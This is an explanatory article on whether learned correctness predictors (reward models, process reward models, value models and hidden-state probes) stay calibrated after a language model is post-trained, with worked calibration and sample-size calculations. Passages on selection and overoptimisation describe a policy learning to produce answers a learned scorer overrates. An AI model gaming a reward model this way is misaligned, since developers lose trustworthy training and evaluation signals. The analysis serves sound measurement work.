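# Does a learned correctness predictor stay calibrated after post-training?

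## What a correctness predictor is, and what post-training changes

A correctness predictor is a trained model that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is, or will be, right. Given a maths problem and a worked solution, it might output 0.8. Developers use these scores to choose one answer out of many, to decide which answers a person should check, and to reward a language model during training. The predictor is calibrated if, at every score, the proportion of answers that are correct is close to the score. For example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct.

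Developers usually fit a correctness predictor to the output of one language model. When that model is trained further, on demonstrations or on rewards, the predictor scores answers from a different model than the one that produced its training data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the standard training methods, noted that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the model being trained has changed. How well the predictor stays calibrated depends on the kind of predictor and on what the training changed.

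### What post-training does to a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. We can therefore treat the model as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a question x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a policy.

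Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the first such policy, and all later training is post-training. The base model is the language model before the round of post-training in question, even if it has already been through earlier rounds. The successor is the policy after that round.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. In distillation, the targets come from a second model, the teacher. The two methods overlap. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on text sampled from a teacher minimises an estimate of the gap between the teacher's token probabilities and the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities at each token are the targets. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*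 (2026) compared training on student-written and teacher-written text with the same loss, so that only the source of the text differed. Elsewhere in the field, "on-policy" likewise means measured or trained on samples from the current policy.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the loop: the model samples answers to a prompt, a reward function gives each answer a number, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. In maths and code the reward can be a plain check, 1 if the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the advantage

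A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. A group in which every answer is right, or every answer wrong, gives no signal at all.

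With an all-or-nothing reward, this kind of training mostly moves probability between answers that the base model could already produce. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for writing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which wrote it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can overcome this limit. Fine-tuning on another model's text is not limited in this way, because the text may contain solutions that the base model would almost never write.

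In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) post-trained three copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in different ways on the same mixture of maths problems. They fine-tuned the first copy on a larger model's solutions that had the right final answer. They trained the second on its own solutions, with the same larger model supplying token-level targets. They trained the third using GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. With majority voting over sampled answers, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 46.2% for the base model to 59.8% for the first copy, 58.5% for the second and 57.4% for the third.

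Post-training can substantially change the base rate, the share of a policy's individual answers that are correct. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's base rate from 44% to 71% across seven sets of maths problems. A predictor that gave every answer a score of 0.44 would have been calibrated before that training and 27 points too low after it.

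### Four kinds of predictor

Predictors differ in what they read, and this determines what their probability refers to.

Some correctness predictors read only the question. Such a predictor is a value model, which estimates how often a given policy would answer the question correctly. Value models are traditionally used as baselines in reinforcement learning. The algorithm subtracts the expected reward from the actual one, so a correct answer counts for +0.1 if the value model predicted 0.9, and for +0.8 if it predicted 0.2. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of sampled answers as its baseline, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often needs far more samples per question as a result. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a predictor that reads the question together with a record of questions the policy has got right and wrong. Its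 follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), used the predictions as a baseline during training and obtained smaller and steadier gradients than GRPO.

A process reward model (PRM) reads an unfinished solution and scores it step by step, often by the chance that it will end correctly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimates that chance with rollouts. The model writing the solution continues it many times from the same point, and the fraction of continuations that reach a correct answer becomes the label. PRMs are typically used to guide search. In the beam search of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the program keeps four partial solutions, extends each in up to twelve ways, ranks the resulting candidates (up to 48) with the PRM, and carries the best four into the next step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search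 in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that choosing among complete answers is a special case of this procedure.

An outcome reward model takes the question and the finished answer as input. Whether that answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, whereas a value model's target changes with the policy. Developers use outcome reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning when they have no answer key. Prolonged training on a learned reward can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

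Finally, a probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. Probes suit monitoring because they can flag a doubtful answer while the model is still writing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to any answer. After it controlled for question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, though they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A probe can be applied at the end of the question, midway through a solution or after the answer, so it overlaps with the other kinds of predictor. But it reads the policy's hidden states, which post-training can change even when the text stays identical.

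Whichever kind of predictor they have, developers can either apply it unchanged to the successor, which makes it a frozen predictor, or refit it by training it again on the successor.

### Calibration and ranking, worked on ten answers

A predictor can fail in two ways. It is poorly calibrated if its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies, and it ranks poorly if it does not give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. The table lists ten invented answers with a predictor's scores, the outcomes (1 for correct) and the squared differences between score and outcome. The last two columns repeat the calculation after adding 0.2 to every score.

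| Answer | Score | Outcome | Squared error | Score + 0.2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.65 | 0.4225 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.2025 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 | 0.80 | 0.6400 |
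| 9 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1725 | 0.60 | 0.2125 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar scores, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, uses bins with equal numbers of answers, which are convenient here. The five lowest scores average 0.20, and one of those five answers is correct. The five highest average 0.60, and three are correct. Both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. The shift raises the averages to 0.40 and 0.80 but leaves the accuracies unchanged, so the ECE becomes 0.20.

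The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predictor's score and the outcome. As the bottom row shows, it is 0.1725 before the shift and 0.2125 after it.

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Four correct and six wrong answers make 24 correct-wrong pairs. Answer 4 scores above three of the wrong answers, answer 7 above five, and answers 9 and 10 above all six. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.83.

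A third predictor, which gives every answer the base rate of 0.4, shows why no single measure is enough.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0.1725 | 0.83 |
| Every score + 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2125 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.50 |

The constant predictor has a perfect ECE even though it gives every answer the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn of this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. With these ten answers, for example, grouping the original scores into five bins of two gives an ECE of 0.23 instead of 0. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and it ranks the constant predictor last, below the predictor whose scores are all 0.2 too high.

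How much the shift matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone choosing the best of the ten answers picks answer 10 either way. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every reward. But the shift does affect a rule that accepts every answer scoring at least 0.6. The rule accepts three answers before the shift, two of them correct, and six afterwards, three of them correct. Recalibration can fix this by changing the map from score to probability without changing the predictor, and here subtracting 0.2 from every score would be enough. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the AUROC.

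### A model's own confidence

A language model can also state how confident it is, or a developer can compute a confidence from its token probabilities. Post-training affects both directly because it changes the parameters that produce them. A frozen outcome reward model keeps the same parameters, but post-training changes the answers it scores. Evidence that a model's own confidence has become less calibrated is therefore not evidence about a separate predictor.

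The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that the AUROC of its stated confidence on maths fell from 0.609 to 0.532, while its ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose. Fan and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and found that both improved, AUROC from 0.644 to 0.775 and ECE from 0.472 to 0.199.

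### Where learned verifiers came from, and why they remain

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an early outcome reward model in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on school maths, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. With more than 400 solutions per problem, performance began to fall, apparently because so large a sample includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

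Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues to tell apart a given generator's solutions. Such cues may not work after the language model changes, because the solutions then come from a different generator.

Automatic checks now do much of this work in maths and code, but they need something to check against. A proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with a key, and where a problem does have one, faulty reasoning can still produce it. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore had mathematicians grade sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a verifier to reproduce those grades, then used the verifier's grades as the reward for a proof-writing model.

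Creative writing and summarisation lack an exact check too. Learned reward models, language models acting as judges, or written rubrics take its place, but *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) notes that they bring their own biases. They can still help. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on the same web questions scored 65.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, with rewards from an answer-checking verifier, and 73.7 with rewards from a reward model. However, a reward model scores quality, so its calibration is defined only once someone decides what counts as a correct answer.

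Without an answer key, checking whether the predictor still works also takes a lot of time. Shao and colleagues found that grading proofs by hand took longer as the problems became harder and the errors subtler. As the generator improved, it kept producing proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt.

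## Working out which errors a new policy can cause

Labeling a successor's answers is expensive, so it helps to know which errors to look for first. We can work out most of them from the predictor's inputs and what its probability refers to.

### Finished answers: only the mix changes

For an outcome reward model, post-training changes how often the policy writes each answer but not whether that answer is right. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of the outcome for any given input stays the same. Here the input is the question with its answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is right.

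*Shift Happens* (2021) notes that such a shift can look harmless, because a classifier estimates exactly the probabilities that have not changed. It can still break calibration, because one score usually covers several kinds of answer. Suppose a predictor gives 0.8 to answers of two types. Answers of type A are right 90% of the time and answers of type B 50% of the time. In the base model's output, 75% of the answers scored 0.8 are of type A, so their accuracy is

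0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80,

and the score is calibrated. Post-training then swaps the shares:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60.

Each answer's score and each type's accuracy are unchanged, but a score of 0.8 is now 20 points too high. If the share of type A had instead grown to 95%, accuracy would have been 0.88 and the score would have been too low. Whether the scores end up too high or too low therefore depends on how the mix changes.

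Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the weakness that makes this possible, which statisticians call grouping loss. In their example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer and 60% of them have it, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in the other. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. For types A and B it is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03, even though the calibration error on the base model is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by splitting cases with similar scores into regions and comparing the outcome rates. A developer can do the same with the base model's labelled answers, for example by splitting each bin by topic or length. If accuracy differs widely between the groups in a bin, the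 bin's calibration depends on their proportions.

Polished but wrong solutions are a plausible type B. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 language models acting as verifiers with 15 models that wrote solutions. Strong generators tended to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the argument, and verifiers often accepted the result. Weak generators contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to catch. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after post-training, but if a successor is a stronger generator, its errors may well become harder to catch in the same way.

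### When a change of mix does no harm

A predictor that gave each answer its true probability of being right would stay calibrated under every policy, because answers with the same score would be equally reliable. But a finished answer is either right or wrong, so its true probability is 1 or 0, and only an infallible checker could always give the correct one. In practice, it would be enough for accuracy to match the scores within every kind of answer that post-training makes more or less common.

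Whether fitting can produce such a predictor depends partly on the model class, the set of functions that the predictor can represent. Gogolashvili and colleagues summarise a result that Shimodaira published in 2000. If the class contains the true function, ordinary fitting finds it given enough data, whatever the mix of training inputs. If the class doesn't contain the true function, it is misspecified, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Fitting then finds the best approximation for the training mix, which can be poor for another mix.

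A more flexible model reduces the problem but does not remove it. Gogolashvili and colleagues analysed kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to models with more parameters than data points. They proved that under misspecification, when the model class does not contain the true function, even the flexible methods converge to an approximation that depends on the training mix. For example, a class of smooth functions cannot contain a function that jumps, as correctness does, since changing one digit can make a right solution wrong. Greater capacity brings the class closer to the true function, so a large predictor should be less affected than a small one.

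Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reasoning to reward models. Let θ₁ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on answers from the old policy π₁, and θ₂ those with the lowest expected loss on answers from the new policy π₂. By definition,

L(θ₁ ; π₂) ≥ L(θ₂ ; π₂),

where L(θ ; π) is the loss of parameters θ on answers from π. More labels from the old policy bring the fitted parameters closer to θ₁, not θ₂, so even unlimited data leaves the gap in place. Their reward model learns from human preferences between pairs of answers, but the inequality holds for any loss, including the ones used to fit correctness predictors. It does not say how large the gap is. Ackermann and colleagues reduce it by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training answers that the new policy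 is more likely to write.

Limited data causes a similar error even when the class does contain the truth. Developers regularise flexible models, which means penalising extreme parameter values to prevent overfitting. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that this pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. The resulting bias is small on average over the old data but can become large when the inputs move into the sparse region. If a successor often writes a kind of solution that the base model rarely wrote, its predictor's inputs move into such a region. Testing on held-out answers from the base model would barely reveal the problem, because few of those answers would be of that kind.

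### Correcting for a new base rate

If post-training has changed how often the policy is right and nothing else that matters to the predictor, a simple formula restores calibration. It uses odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

[b / (1 − b)] × [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)],

where b is the base rate. If the second factor stays the same while the base rate goes from b₁ to b₂, then

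new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)].

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives the equivalent formula for any number of classes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) writes the formula as a multiplication of odds and uses it to adjust medical risk scores to populations where a disease is more or less common.

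Suppose accuracy falls from 0.36 to 0.17, perhaps because post-training for another skill has damaged the policy's maths. The base-rate odds fall from 0.5625 to about 0.205, so the formula multiplies all odds by 0.364. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 0.364, or a probability of 0.27. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1.46, or a probability of 0.59. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a rise in accuracy from 0.44 to 0.71, which Fan and colleagues measured when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO.

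| Original score | Corrected, base rate 0.36 → 0.17 | Corrected, base rate 0.44 → 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of cases from two classes and applied it to test sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the cases. When that class made up 10%, correcting with the true proportion raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. The cases within each class always came from the same distribution, so these test sets satisfied the formula's assumption.

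For a correctness predictor, the assumption is that the distribution of scores among right answers and the distribution among wrong answers each stay the same. Flores and colleagues justify it in medicine on the grounds that a disease causes its symptoms, and causes much the same ones whether it is common or rare. With finished answers the direction is reversed, because the text determines whether the answer is right. The assumption may still hold approximately if how often the policy is right changes without much change in what its right and wrong answers look like.

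The two-type example shows what happens when it fails. If we add a second group of answers, as large as the first, that score 0.2 and are right 20% of the time both before and after post-training, the overall base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The formula then multiplies all odds by two thirds. The scores of 0.8 become 0.73, which is closer to the true 0.60 but still too high. The scores of 0.2, which were accurate, become 0.14. The average gap between score and accuracy only falls from 0.10 to 0.09.

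AUROC partially tests the assumption, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. If both distributions stay the same, the AUROC does too. In the example it falls from 0.80 to 0.71, so the assumption is false there. A stable AUROC would not prove the assumption, since both distributions can shift together and leave the AUROC unchanged.

*Variation in Verification* suggests that the assumption is more likely to fail for wrong answers than for right ones. The generator's strength strongly affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers, but had a fairly mild effect on how often they recognised right ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from a policy with a base rate of 0.4, so an accepted answer has a 0.75 probability of being right. If post-training raises the base rate to 0.6, the correction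 formula raises that probability to 0.87. But if the new policy's errors are harder to spot and the verifier now accepts 40% of them, the true probability is 0.77, which is much closer to the uncorrected figure than to the corrected one.

### Questions and unfinished solutions: the target moves

The probability that a value model should predict changes with the policy. The same is true of a process reward model trained to predict whether an unfinished solution will end correctly, because a stronger policy can correctly finish a solution that a weaker one would get wrong.

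Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let c be a question with the steps written so far, r(c) the predictor's score, and q₁(c) and q₂(c) the chances that the old and the new policy would complete c correctly. Then

r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

The first bracket is the predictor's error on the policy that supplied its training labels. The second is the difference between the two policies' success rates, which more data from the old policy cannot reduce. Suppose the predictor scores a partial solution 0.70, and the old policy would complete it correctly 65% of the time and the new policy 85% of the time. The predictor's error on the new policy is −0.15, made up of +0.05 from the predictor's error on the old policy and −0.20 from the change of policy.

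The two parts can also cancel. If the old policy would succeed 60% of the time and the successor 70%, a score of 0.70 is too high for the old policy but happens to be right for the successor. Better training on the old policy would move the score towards 0.60 and make it less accurate for the successor.

For a finished answer nothing remains to be written, so q₁ and q₂ are equal and the second bracket is zero. The first bracket still matters, because the successor writes different solutions, and the predictor may do worse on those than on the ones in its training data. A process reward model also scores partial solutions, so both the mix of solutions and the target can change at once.

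Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts in a process reward model for maths problems with images, which they built on InternVL3-8B, a model that takes images and text. When success rates came from the policy that had supplied its training labels, the reward model's errors centred on zero on new problems similar to its training data and were substantially larger on a geometry dataset held out of training. They then measured success rates with a much weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, which continued each partial solution 16 times. The reward model now overestimated success on average, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems.

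With only 16 continuations, an estimated success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, so some of the spread in the errors is sampling noise. This noise would not push the average in one direction, though, and the change of policy is the most likely cause of the overestimate on the familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on the unfamiliar problems, but the predictor's own error may also have contributed there. The experiment went from a strong policy to a weak one. When post-training improves the policy, the second bracket is negative and the frozen predictor will tend to underestimate success.

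The predictor will underestimate by different amounts on different questions. GRPO gets no signal from a question if all the sampled answers are wrong, so a question far beyond the base model may stay unsolved while a less difficult one becomes easy. The base-rate formula multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so its probability would be too high for the first question and too low for the second, even if it got the average right.

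A predictor would need to rely on cues that change with the policy to avoid this error without new training. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests for such cues using pairs of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The test keeps only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other incorrectly. A predictor that relied only on a question's difficulty would give the same score at both checkpoints, so its AUROC on these questions would be exactly 0.5, however well calibrated it was on the full set.

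One method they tested, self-consistency, takes the probability the model assigns to its own answer, counting equivalent wordings together. On *Jeopardy!* questions answered by the 8-billion-parameter model Marin, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, close to the 0.890 of a confidence estimator fitted directly to the later checkpoints. On the questions where the checkpoints differed, its AUROC was 0.760 and the fitted estimator's was 0.825. Wang and colleagues also found that estimators with the same performance on one checkpoint could behave very differently on others. They used pretraining checkpoints and confidence produced by the model itself, so the numbers do not carry over to a separate predictor after post-training, but their explanation does. Many functions fit one policy equally well, whether they rely on fixed features of the question or on signs of what the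 policy can do, and data from that policy alone cannot distinguish them.

### Probes: the input moves as well

The policy's hidden states are the most likely place to find signs of what it can do, which is one reason to use a probe. But post-training can change those states even for identical text, and the damage to the probe's calibration depends on how they change.

The simplest probe computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are fitted weights, and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. Suppose post-training adds the same vector d to every hidden state. The sum then changes by w · d for every answer, which multiplies all the odds by e^(w · d). If w · d is 1, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73. The answers keep their order, so recalibration is enough to repair the probe. This error looks the same as one caused by a new base rate, although the policy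 may be right as often as before.

A rotation does more harm. If the direction that separates right from wrong answers turns away from w, the probe picks up less of the signal and ranks answers worse. Recalibration cannot repair the ranking, so the probe has to be refitted on the new hidden states. Even refitting will not help if post-training has removed the information from the layer the probe reads.

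*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes as GRPO trained a model on a coding reward. The frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. The old probe became less compatible with later hidden states, but the comparison cannot separate a rotation of those states from a loss of information in them. The probes decoded facts stated in the prompt rather than predicting correctness.

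### Selection favours overrated answers

So far the successor could have changed in any direction, and the predictor could have either overestimated or underestimated correctness. Once the predictor's scores influence which answers appear, it tends to overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so overestimates are more common among the chosen options than among all options.

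Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers has this effect even if the policy does not change. Suppose a predictor gives 1% of wrong answers a score above 0.9. On a question that the policy cannot solve, the chance that at least one of 100 independent samples scores that high is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 400 samples it is 98%. The predictor can be calibrated over all sampled answers and still be badly overconfident about the ones selected on hard questions.

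Training on the score also changes which answers the policy writes. The overall bias of the scores is

average score − accuracy = the average of s(y) − c(y) over answers y from the policy,

where s(y) is the score and c(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the base model's answers, a calibrated predictor has overestimates and underestimates that cancel. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and among them the overestimates. Imagine that one base-model answer in a thousand has a layout that earns a score of 0.95 although the answer is always wrong. Such answers add less than 0.001 to the average gap, too little for a calibration test to detect. If training on the score raises their share to 30%, they add 0.285. This is one route to overoptimisation.

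Bastani and colleagues, who study decisions such as pricing and medical treatment, construct a case in which the problem arises even with unlimited data and no noise. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the treatment goes from 0 to 0.98, then drops back to 0 at a treatment of 1. A straight line through the origin fits these data well, with a mean squared error of about 0.007. But the line predicts the best outcome, 0.99, at a treatment of 1, where the true outcome is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data to check the first would give the same wrong prediction.

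They also ran a simulation of matching refugees to cities, designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each city and then optimises the assignment. Its estimated gains were around 60%, and fitting the evaluation model on separate data did not remove the bias. A second correctness predictor fitted to the base model's answers is likewise a weak check on a successor trained against the first, because both predictors are likely to be wrong about the same rare answers.

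The table shows which of these failures can affect each type of frozen predictor. Process reward models appear twice because some predict the chance of eventual success, while others score only the validity of the steps so far, which does not depend on the policy.

| Predictor | Can the mix of inputs change? | Can the right probability for the same text change? | Can the same text give a different input? | Can selection favour overestimates? |
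|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Yes | No | No | Yes, when it chooses or rewards answers |
| Process reward model, chance of success | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, when it guides search or rewards steps |
| Process reward model, validity of steps | Yes | No | No | Yes, when it guides search or rewards steps |
| Value model reading only the question | Only if the questions change | Yes | No | Only if its scores decide which questions the policy answers |
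| Probe at the end of the question | Only if the questions change | Yes | Yes | Only if its scores decide which questions the policy answers |
| Probe partway through a solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it guides search or training |
| Probe after a finished answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, when it chooses or rewards answers |

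## Measuring calibration on the successor's own answers

A predictor's inputs show which errors are possible, but a developer must label a sample of the successor's answers as correct or incorrect and compare the labels with the predictor's scores to find out which errors have occurred and how large they are.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The test questions should resemble those the predictor will be used on. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fitted one predictor to eight language models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and then froze it. On MMLU answers from two models not used in the fitting, its ECE was 0.017 and 0.029. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ECE was 0.105, although its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. In this test, new questions worsened calibration far more than new models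 did, so a developer who tests only on a convenient benchmark could miss an error of this size.

Changing the answers can also affect calibration more than changing the questions. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI, 2023) measured how well a reward model's confidence matched its accuracy at picking which of two summaries people preferred. Its ECE was 0.145 on English text. Translating only the source texts into other languages lowered it to 0.108, while translating only the summaries raised it to 0.200. These shifts were artificial and the labels recorded preference rather than correctness, so the study provides little evidence about post-training. A developer still needs to measure calibration on real questions and the successor's real answers.

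The successor should answer with the same prompt, temperature and token limit that it will have in deployment. Post-training can make answers longer, for example, and an answer that hits the token limit before its conclusion is marked wrong. If the predictor will be used to choose among several answers, the developer should label a separate sample of the chosen ones, because selection favours answers that the predictor overrates.

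One answer to each of 1,000 questions gives a more precise estimate of calibration than ten answers to each of 100. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so a repeated answer adds less information than an answer to a new question. If the answers to each question were always all correct or all incorrect, the effective sample size would be the number of questions.

Answers are easy to label when there is an answer key. For free-form answers, Xiao and colleagues used a language model that could see the reference answer to do the labelling. Labelling errors distort measured calibration most when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. If 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect answers are mislabelled, answers that are right 95% of the time would appear to be right 90.5% of the time, and a calibrated predictor would look overconfident by 4.5 points at that score.

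### How many labels are enough

The simplest measurement is the average score minus the accuracy. It shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall, and sampling noise does not bias it. Expected calibration error (ECE) gives more detail but needs many more labels, because it averages the absolute gaps between score and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations add up instead of canceling out.

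Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor scores 100 answers, and we sort them into ten bins of ten. In a bin where every score is 0.5, we expect five right answers but will often get four or six, or sometimes three or seven. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.12. It is about 0.06 in a bin where every score is 0.05 or 0.95. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ECE comes to roughly 0.1, although the true calibration error is zero. In general it is about

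0.31 × √(B / n)

for B bins and n independent labels. With ten bins, this is close to 1/√n.

| Labelled answers | ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor, ten bins | Standard error of average score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Xiao and colleagues tested on about 3,500 answers. For that sample size, the formula gives an ECE of 0.017 for a perfectly calibrated predictor with ten bins and evenly spread scores. The lower of their two ECE figures is about the same.

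Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how often a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect miscalibration. The test needed more than 10,000 labels to detect an error of 2 points. With fewer than 500 labels, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. They also found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. To find what ECE a predictor could get by chance if it were perfectly calibrated, a developer can keep its scores, randomly mark each answer right with probability equal to its score, and compute the ECE, repeating the last two steps many times. If the measured ECE lies within the resulting range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

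Another approach uses separate labels to find the errors and to measure them. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration map, which converts each score into an estimated accuracy, on part of the labelled sample. For each remaining answer, they note only whether the map raises the score (+1) or lowers it (−1), multiply this sign by outcome minus score, and average the results. Take answers that score 0.8 but are right 60% of the time. If the map lowers the score, each wrong answer contributes +0.8 and each right one −0.2, so the average is

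0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20,

which is the true gap. For a calibrated predictor, outcome minus score averages zero whatever the sign, so chance deviations no longer add up. A poor map picks some wrong signs, which can only lower the expected estimate.

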